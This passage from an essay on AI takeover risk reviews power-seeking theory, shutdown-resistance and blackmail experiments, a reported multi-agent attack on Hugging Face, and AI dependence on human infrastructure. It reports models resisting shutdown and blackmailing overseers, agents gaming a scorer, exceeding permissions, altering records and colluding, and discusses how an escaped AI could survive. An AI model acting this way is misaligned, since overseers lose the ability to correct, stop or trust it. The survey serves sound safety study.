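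TechCentral.ie also calls the comparison sexist for assuming that care is feminine. A machine with only a maternal instinct might also be less reliable than a human mother, since no neighbours or courts would be watching it. Evolution had millions of years to produce parental care, yet some parents still neglect their children.

In November 2025, an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had started work on the idea, and he said "not really". Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has since tried it in a tiny simulated world. A few simulated people get thirsty, and a neural network can either bring them water or carry on with a task that earns it a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned. A second network acts as the mother during training. It judges the actions the first network proposes and blocks harmful ones, and it is removed when training ends.

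The trained network scores each action by how much harm it would lead to, both immediately and later. A veto then removes every action that scores too low, as long as a better one is available. Balogh shows that a simple penalty isn't always enough, because a reward for the network's own task that can grow without limit will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty for leaving someone thirsty. With the veto, the size of that reward doesn't affect which actions are allowed. In a further experiment that also tested what the networks said to people, they did no avoidable harm in 486 trials.

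The experiment shows that a network can keep putting people first without its teacher, at least in a world simple enough to describe completely. Hinton makes a harder claim, that a machine able to remove its own care for people wouldn't want to. Balogh protects the veto from the network's own learning but has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep it.

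## Whether machines would try to take control

Hinton expects capable machines to seek control even if nobody designs them to, and LeCun doesn't. Some researchers have tried to settle the question by proving theorems about ideal decision-makers, and others by testing whether real AI systems resist shutdown when given the chance. Researchers can also study real misbehaviour in the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

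### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the first formal theory of how ideal agents tend to behave when their goals are unknown. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, earns some reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan. They then asked for what share of possible goals a particular action would be best.

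Suppose a robot reaches a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, somebody switches it off for good. If it turns right, it can spend the rest of its time in the library, the workshop or the garden. The four endings are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the robot, but nobody knows which ending has which value. There are 24 ways to assign the values. In 6 of them, being off is worth 10, so the robot turns left. In the other 18, the best ending is one of the three rooms, so it turns right. Three-quarters of the possible goals therefore favour avoiding the shutdown, although none of them gives survival any special value. With *n* rooms on the right, the share is

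*n* / (*n* + 1)

and with 99 rooms it reaches 99%.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. If the value of each ending is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a robot that is switched off gets 1/2 on average, because it has only one possible ending. A robot that can choose among three rooms gets 3/4 on average, because it can pick the best one. Turning right, which leads to the rooms, therefore gives the robot more power and is also best for most goals.

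The same reasoning applies to larger worlds, such as the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of handing out rewards make survival the better choice, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. The result is about where a patient agent ends up in the long run, so it doesn't imply that the agent will seek power at every step, and in some worlds gaining power is a detour for most goals.

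The theorems cover only perfect planners in finite worlds, and trained systems are rarely perfect planners. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over but don't prove it. They also point out that counting all goals equally ignores designers' usual efforts to specify a good one. If the designers made being off worth 10 whenever someone asked the robot to shut down, it would turn left no matter how many rooms were on the right. Turning right also doesn't take anything from anyone, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

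### What survives the critics

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the same idea in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagined picking an agent's desires at random and asked which choices they would favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later. Turner and colleagues had also found the last of these. He found no bias towards the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

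Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that real systems may have many goals. Staying on might help a system prove theorems, but if it also cares about people's wishes, it may still stop when they ask. A shutdown problem would end in catastrophe only if the system kept resisting even when carrying on would be catastrophic, and a catastrophe would set back many goals. As with the off-switch game, this helps only if developers can make the system care about people.

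Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved in 2024 that under six conditions an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome of staying on. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with its off button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. His dog would like to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. A request could affect an AI system in the same way, either because it is evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or because the system cares about doing what people ask. He adds that his dog "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me". But people spent thousands of years breeding dogs to live with them, and owners can usually overpower their dogs.

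In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the work of Turner and colleagues to trained systems. They assumed that training determines how a system behaves in situations it has already met, and that every goal consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. If a goal favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for some other lasting state gives an equally likely goal that doesn't. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown.

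Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is wrong. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about not stealing albino snakes, and language models also apply lessons to new cases. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to predict how today's systems will behave. But bad lessons can also carry over to new cases. If a company mostly rewards a system for finishing tasks despite obstacles, the system may treat a person who tells it to stop as another obstacle. Thorstad accepts that training may include too little practice with shutdown requests.

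The theorems are therefore consistent with a narrower claim, that a system has a reason to stay on if its goals include an unfinished task and nothing that weighs against resisting shutdown. Only experiments can show whether real systems have such goals.

### Blackmail and maths problems

In the best-known experiment, run in 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to a set of fictional emails. As Thorstad recounts, the model could work out from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

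Lynch and colleagues then tested 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. A threat of replacement sometimes led to blackmail even when the model had no other conflict with the company. This is some of the strongest experimental evidence for something like self-preservation.

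It is hard to know how much to infer from such an artificial story, in which the emails put the affair right next to the shutdown and the model had few other ways to prevent being shut down. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was in a test, it chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This makes it less likely that the model was simply acting out a story it had recognised as fiction. It also means that models good at spotting tests may look safer than they are.

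Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

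The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When they told Grok 4 to shut down even if this interrupted its task, it resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% only when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also notes that resisting harmed nobody and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later repeated the test with clearer instructions. Three leading models stopped resisting once they knew they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem.

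The same thing happened when the models were told that they would be erased and replaced by a more capable system. If they had been trying to survive, this should have made them resist more. The result fits better with models that were trying to finish the maths problems and weren't sure which instruction took priority. But Lynch and colleagues found that a threat of replacement could lead to blackmail, so neither experiment settles the matter for all models.

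### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare such experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers lived and worked closely with their animals and reported striking successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a name for it or signed about the water and the bird separately. When Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers.

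Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming. Researchers attribute human traits to the systems too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and rarely have a theory precise enough to test. The blackmail story is easy to remember and repeat, as Washoe's swan was, but we can't tell from a threatening email whether the model feared for its existence, was pursuing some other goal, or was completing the kind of story in which blackmail usually happens.

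The critique is about what researchers can infer and doesn't show that the systems are harmless. If a machine blackmails a manager, the harm to the manager is the same whatever caused the behavior. But the cause matters for predicting what the machine would do in a different office where there was no affair to discover.

### A test across 63,000 cases

*ShutdownMod*, a test published by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues in October 2026, avoids some of these weaknesses. It takes the record of an AI agent doing ordinary programming work, inserts a request to stop, and examines how a model continues. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. It can also check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator, so it needn't guess whether the request is a trick.

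The team, which includes Thornley, tested seven models on 150 tasks. They inserted each of six kinds of request at ten points, for a total of 63,000 cases. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recorded conversations with software developers.

They also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a third test, they hid a fake stop request in a file or database result that the model read while working, so that the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

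| Model | Didn't stop when it could check the request | Didn't stop when it couldn't check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

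Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't verify, but it obeyed every request it could verify. A researcher who tested only unverifiable requests might have concluded that the model was resisting shutdown, when it may have been careful about whom it obeyed. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the first two columns, but almost anyone could have stopped it.

In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine, so doubt doesn't explain every refusal. In one case on SWE-bench, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. When another message said that its text budget was almost used up and ordered it to stop, Kimi treated the order as a deadline, writing that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out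 of budget".

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the reasons that models gave for carrying on. On Terminal-Bench 2, models called the request suspicious in 39% of responses, though they rarely used the signature check in those cases, and they put the task first in 22%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in 52% of responses. A wish to survive isn't among the main categories, although a mixed group of other reasons makes up 8% to 17% of responses. The researchers warn that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

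On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% near the start of a task to 6.1% near the end, and across the models, claims to be nearly finished became more common late in the work. This looks more like reluctance to abandon a job than fear of shutdown, which would presumably be as strong at the start. Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 instead fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it became less suspicious of the requests.

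### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible to complete. Over the next few days, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the 700 or so attackers were among about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attackers had already worked out the answers to the test, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers found in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging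 Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get round.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents active when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

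Little of this looks like individual self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs while sending useful information to the others. Agents acting as recruiters sought out others with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks.

A group can seek power even if its members, like ants in a colony, don't protect themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, on how strongly the AI agents in one incident favoured collective efforts over their own goals. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried partly about how fast such abilities were improving, and she wasn't sure there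 would be another warning in time.

As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Their activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack failed to reveal anything useful about the scorer, though many agents' runs also ended around then. But agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems, and many showed interest in altering the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the scorer and the agents' reasoning didn't mention fooling people, though the same skill would also work on people.

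The evidence about motive has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model involved. About 7% of the records they examined had false entries, though all the ones they noticed were small tests. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones reports that the investigators weren't confident they would have caught it lying. They also had no mandate to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

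Cheating of this kind is common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that tamper with the tests meant to check their work, reason openly about fooling the grader, and sometimes do so after being told not to. In February and March, METR had already studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks.

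METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made these deployments hard to shut down. "Motive" here means anything that might lead an agent to attempt something harmful, so an agent determined to pass a test could have a motive without wanting power.

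### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. The model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its permissions without checking back.

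The model had also become more persistent. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. The persistence that keeps an agent working after a program crashes may also make it keep trying when it lacks permission.

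This would explain the overreach without any wish for power. It might also explain some of the deception, since a system rewarded for appearing to finish has a reason to exaggerate what it has done. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI had yet to find the root cause. The company planned to keep the underlying model and train it by rewarding correct behaviour. That might make later versions honest, or it might teach them to misbehave only where nobody is checking, which is what Bostrom's treacherous turn would look like early on.

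Making agents less persistent can make them less useful. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. Such an agent has little reason to resist a shutdown. But in a small world where it could collect more coins by staying for five steps instead of two, it would leave after two about half the time, however many coins it missed. A company would find it hard to sell an assistant like that for long projects.

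### How to tell overreach from a drive for control

Most of the evidence suggests that AI systems overreach in pursuit of a task. The main exception is the blackmail experiments, where the threat of replacement alone sometimes led models to blackmail. None of these studies found a system trying to gain lasting control over people. They do count against LeCun's view, since the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone having built in a wish to do so. The attack better fits the argument from instrumental goals, because the agents thought breaking in would help them pass a test.

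The two explanations predict different behavior once the task is over. An agent that only wants to finish its work should let people switch it off and give up any access it has gained. One that wants control should try to keep both. Of the messages ShutdownMod tested, the one announcing that the task had been cancelled triggered the least resistance in all three settings. This hints that the agents resisted in order to finish their work, but that message didn't order the agent to shut down. A better test would cancel the task first, then try to shut the agent down and see whether it resisted.

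Researchers could also make power and success conflict by giving an agent a task it can finish only by handing its administrator access to somebody else. An agent that prioritises the task will hand over the access, while one that prioritises control will keep it and fail. The self-sacrifice in July resembles the first response, although those agents gave up their own chances for the group's research but did not give up the group's access. It would help to know what they did with that access later, but OpenAI had limited METR's investigation to events up to 13 July, and agents continued to compromise its systems after that date.

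A system hiding its aims could pass any of these tests if it recognised them as tests. That is one reason METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, as The Decoder reports. If investigators traced an attack to training that rewarded cheating, and the behaviour stopped when developers removed those rewards, overreach would be the better explanation. If agents trained on very different tasks kept acquiring access that none of their tasks required, a drive for control would be more likely.

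The difference will matter less as companies give agents longer jobs, because an agent told to run a company for ten years always has unfinished work.

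## How much human work machines need today

An AI agent can run only while its computers have electricity, cooling and working parts. People provide these through the AI production stack, which is everything that keeps AI running and growing, from mines and chip factories to power plants, data centres and repair crews. Planned Obsolescence compares maintaining this stack to a living body's constant fight against decay. Machines already do most of the routine work at some steps, but every step still involves people.

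### From quartz to chips

Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made of very pure quartz, and much of that quartz comes from mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene hit the area in September 2024, the two companies that run the mines had to stop production until crews restored power and repaired the damage.

Some mines need few people on site. Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia use driverless trucks and trains, which staff in Perth supervise from about 1,500 kilometres away. But people still blast the rock and repair the trucks, and many smaller mines are much less automated.

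In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss why the last bit of human work matters. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that supplies something essential. Even if robots do 99% of the work there, someone has to be at the mine to do the rest. The same is true of logging and of crawling under buildings to connect cables, so one group of workers in one place couldn't do it all.

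Wafer makers melt the refined silicon, slowly pull a single large crystal out of it, then slice the crystal into wafers and polish them. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers. Machines do the slicing and polishing, while technicians maintain the furnaces and work out why a crystal is defective.

Chip factories then use lithography machines to print patterns on the wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced AI chips. It has more than 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Each machine has around 100,000 parts. ASML's engineers assemble it, take it apart for shipping, rebuild it at the customer's factory and help keep it running. It is hard to say how many people this step requires, because most suppliers also make products unrelated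 to AI.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people, even though carriers on overhead tracks move wafers between machines in its factories. Lee expects that such factories have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly because machines break. He also suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Lee says he doesn't know the industry well, so this is a guess, but it illustrates why the number of people on a factory floor can understate how much the factory depends on them, since even one that needs only ten people a shift stops if nobody can replace them.

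### Buildings, electricity and cooling

The finished chips go into data centres, which take far more people to build than to run. Several thousand people were working on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2025. Builders can save some work on site by ordering factory-made sections, but electricians still have to connect them to one another and to the grid.

Electricity requires many more people. About 76 million people worldwide worked in energy in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025). The agency defines energy work broadly, including people who make cars or improve the energy efficiency of buildings as well as those who work in mines, power plants and grids.

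Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The same share of the world's energy jobs would be about 1.1 million people. A grid serving only data centres would need more than 1.5% of its current staff, because a power line needs the same repair crew whether it supplies a data centre alone or a whole city as well.

Energy companies are already short of workers. In an IEA survey of more than 700 companies, trade unions and educators, over half reported critical hiring bottlenecks. Applied technical jobs make up more than half of the energy workforce, compared with a quarter of jobs in the wider economy. Rienergia, an Italian energy publication, lists electricians, pipefitters and line workers among the occupations in short supply. Data-centre builders compete with grid companies for many of the same workers. The shortage suggests that machines can't yet do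 these jobs at a reasonable price, though it also gives companies a strong reason to develop machines that can.

Power plants differ a lot in how much human attention they need. Many hydroelectric stations, wind farms and solar farms run with nobody on site, and technicians visit when something needs repair. A nuclear reactor in the United States must have a licensed operator at the controls whenever it is running.

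AI can also make a grid harder to manage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its Llama 3 language models, says that tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on) sometimes started or stopped work together. This could instantly change the data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts.

Nearly all that power turns into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers have to remove. Software controls most of this equipment, but people clean the filters, treat the water and fix the leaks. In July 2022, cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centres in London during a heatwave, and some servers had to go offline. Meta found that even in ordinary weather, Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

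### Daily repairs

GPU servers fail orders of magnitude more often than ordinary cloud servers, according to research cited in *TrainMover* (2024). Llama 3's largest model trained on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Only three problems in that period required significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest.

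The machines were mostly working around faults rather than repairing themselves. When a GPU fails, software can remove its server from the job, bring in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Somebody still has to repair or replace the broken server. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes in its simulations that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, and says this may be too optimistic. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimates that to cope with GPU failures, a large system would need 5% to 20% more capacity than it uses.

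Newer data from Meta shows that software can now do much of the diagnosis. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for the machine holding up a training run. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The paper also describes a method that lets most of a 100,000-GPU system keep training while one part recovers, which raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

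People still had to deal with the strangest faults. In a job with about 32,000 GPUs, calculation errors caused 37 interruptions. Some of these errors caused no crash and showed up only in tests of the model. Staff traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

A smaller cluster in South Korea had similar problems in 2025. According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), five organisations had to share their monitoring data to find the cause of a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Software that automatically restarted failed training sessions got them running again in 4 out of 12 episodes. This was a higher success rate than manual restarts achieved, but the software couldn't do much about lasting faults.

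### How long the chips would last without repair

The failures reported for Llama 3 give a rough idea of how quickly GPUs would be lost if all repair work stopped but the electricity and cooling stayed on. The report's table attributes 268 of the 419 interruptions to GPU faults, while its text gives a share of 58.7%, or 246. The higher number is probably right, because the table's counts add up to 419 but the percentages add up to only about 95%.

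The yearly failure rate per GPU is then

(268 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. If each fault permanently destroys one GPU and the rate stays the same, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−0.11*t*). Half of them are gone after

ln 2 / 0.11 ≈ 6.3 years

This half-life would be one-eighth as long if one dead GPU put its whole server out of use, because a server of this kind usually holds eight GPUs, as in Lablup's cluster.

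The newer Meta job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the newer job's interruptions to hardware. Even if every hardware fault destroyed a GPU, the half-life would still be longer than Llama 3's.

| Faults counted | Each fault disables one GPU | Each fault disables a server of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: GPU faults only | Half gone in 6.3 years | Half gone in 9 months |
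| Newer Meta job: all hardware faults | Half gone in 8.5 years | Half gone in 13 months |

The bottom row may be too optimistic, because Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a system with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. At eight GPUs per server, that is nearly three times the failure rate per server that they measured.

But most faults don't destroy anything. Lablup recorded 17 failures among 504 GPUs in 55 days, and ten of these produced an error code from the GPU's own software. The standard response to all ten was to reset the GPU, reboot the server or restart the program, all of which software can do. Faults also tend to recur on the same machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use, so the other servers might last longer than the table suggests.

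Aging would have the opposite effect if GPUs wear out as quickly as AI Impacts estimates. Failure patterns also vary from place to place. Cui found that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's newer job. This evidence fits a half-life of anywhere from several months to about a decade.

An AI system could keep running after some of its GPUs failed. Training a large model can take tens of thousands of GPUs working together, but a copy of a finished model can often run on a single server. So if chip failure were the only problem, some copies might still be running many years later.

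### Why the electricity would fail first

A data centre can run only as long as its shortest-lived essential part, and the GPUs would probably outlast the power supply. The table below shows how long stored energy and fuel typically last, with the GPUs for comparison.

| Part of the system | How long it lasts without resupply or repair |
|---|---|
| Data-centre batteries | Minutes |
| Diesel for backup generators | About 12 hours to a few days |
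| Coal stored at a power station | Weeks to a few months |
| Fuel in a nuclear reactor | 18 to 24 months |
| Half of the GPUs | Several months to about a decade |

Data centres use their batteries and diesel only when the grid fails. Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for 12 hours. Operators usually keep more and expect a delivery before the fuel runs out. If the cooling stopped while the GPUs were still running, they would overheat within minutes or shut down automatically to prevent damage.

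The fuel figures are upper limits, because a power station can stop long before its fuel runs out. At many coal plants, people drive bulldozers to move coal from the pile to the conveyor. Gas plants often store little fuel and rely on pipelines, which need working compressors. Automatic systems would shut down a nuclear reactor after a serious fault, and nobody would be there to restart it.

The grid also fails if people neglect it. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the electricity company hadn't trimmed. An alarm system had failed, so the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Crews reconnected most of them within a couple of days, but without crews, the first blackout of this size could be permanent.

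Nobody has ever left a national grid running without staff, so how long one would last is uncertain. If everyone died, demand would fall sharply, and automatic controls might cope for a while or fail almost at once. The grid seems more likely to last days or weeks than years. This supports the RAND team's claim that the infrastructure AI depends on would shut down without people.

A data centre that drew its power directly from an unstaffed hydroelectric station could last longer than others, and might run for months until debris blocked the water intake or a pump failed. An AI system that expected to lose its human workers would have good reason to move to one.

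### What copying itself would change

To move, an AI system would have to copy itself onto other computers. Models' success rate on 11 simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models are currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

A successful copy would still depend on people, though on different ones. Suppose a model escapes from a data centre in Texas to rented servers in Frankfurt. It now needs German technicians and power plants instead of Texan ones, as well as a cloud company that will cut it off if nobody pays. Both data centres get their replacement chips from TSMC.

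With copies in ten countries, the model could keep running through a blackout in any one of them, and no single company could shut it down. But if technicians and grid operators stopped work everywhere, all ten copies would fail within a fairly short time of one another.

Planned Obsolescence suggests that a system could also make itself smaller, so that more copies fit on the same computers. This would help it keep running on fewer GPUs as others broke, but it would still need somebody to keep the power on.

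### How many people today's AI needs

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra says she doesn't know the number and wants someone to map the whole stack, recording what people and robots do at each step and how the number of people changes over time.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people whose work AI depends on. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimated the size of the American AI workforce in 2026, but included only people who design, train and deploy AI systems, not those who make the chips or run the power plants. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that machines would need to sustain themselves, including ways to provide spare parts and protect hardware from weather and animals. The list would be a useful start for mapping the jobs involved, but it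 doesn't include how many people do each one. Yamakawa also asked language models how hard each technology would be to develop, but their answers are weak evidence of what machines can do.

Machines plausibly need the work of tens of millions of people, but the number depends heavily on whom one counts. TSMC and ASML together employ little more than 120,000 people. The total reaches tens of millions only if it includes a large share of workers in mining, energy, construction and transport, most of whom mainly serve other customers. Including the farmers who feed these workers and the teachers who train their replacements would raise it further.

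Cotra also asks the separate question of how many people could die today without affecting AI. Billions of people have no direct role in the stack, so AI systems might keep running without most of them. But losing a few thousand specialists at ASML and TSMC could stop the supply of advanced chips, even though existing chips would keep working for years. A count of the people AI depends on would be more useful if it included how hard each group is to replace and how soon its loss would affect AI systems.

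The number of people an AI system needs still matters for judging the risk of a takeover. If it needed a million people all over the world, it would have to keep a large part of the economy working. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, it might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

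## Whether machines could take over that work, and when

If machines need tens of millions of people today, an AI system that killed everyone would also destroy itself, and this would remain true until machines could keep running without any people. In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagreed about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

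Neither forecast comes from a formal model. Lee's comes mostly from reporting on robots. About six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back.

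Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more generally intelligent. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every remote job in the early 2030s. She thinks such systems might then need only a year or two to get control of enough robots to make more of themselves. Lee also wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years. Most of Cotra's ten years is therefore spent waiting for better AI, while most of Lee's fifty is spent afterwards, building enough robot bodies that work well enough.

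Cotra's forecast also requires people to put the machines to work. If everyone died while people were still repairing the power stations, even a very capable AI might not be able to build robots in time to take over the repairs. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready, because AI companies like new technology and could take over slow suppliers. This is easier to believe about chip design than about power grids, which are heavily regulated and mostly belong to other companies.

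Yamakawa consulted language models, though their answers are weak evidence. According to those answers, machines could take more than a century to become completely self-sufficient with current technology, but much less with human help.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines could take over an industry long before people became useless in it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra therefore defines three milestones by what would happen to output if either people or AI systems stopped working. For example, suppose together they make 100 chips an hour (this number and those below are invented).

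| Stage | Test | AI systems alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Without people, output stops | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy | Without people, some output continues | 1 | 80 |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems costs more than losing the people | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy | Removing the people increases output | 101 | 5 |

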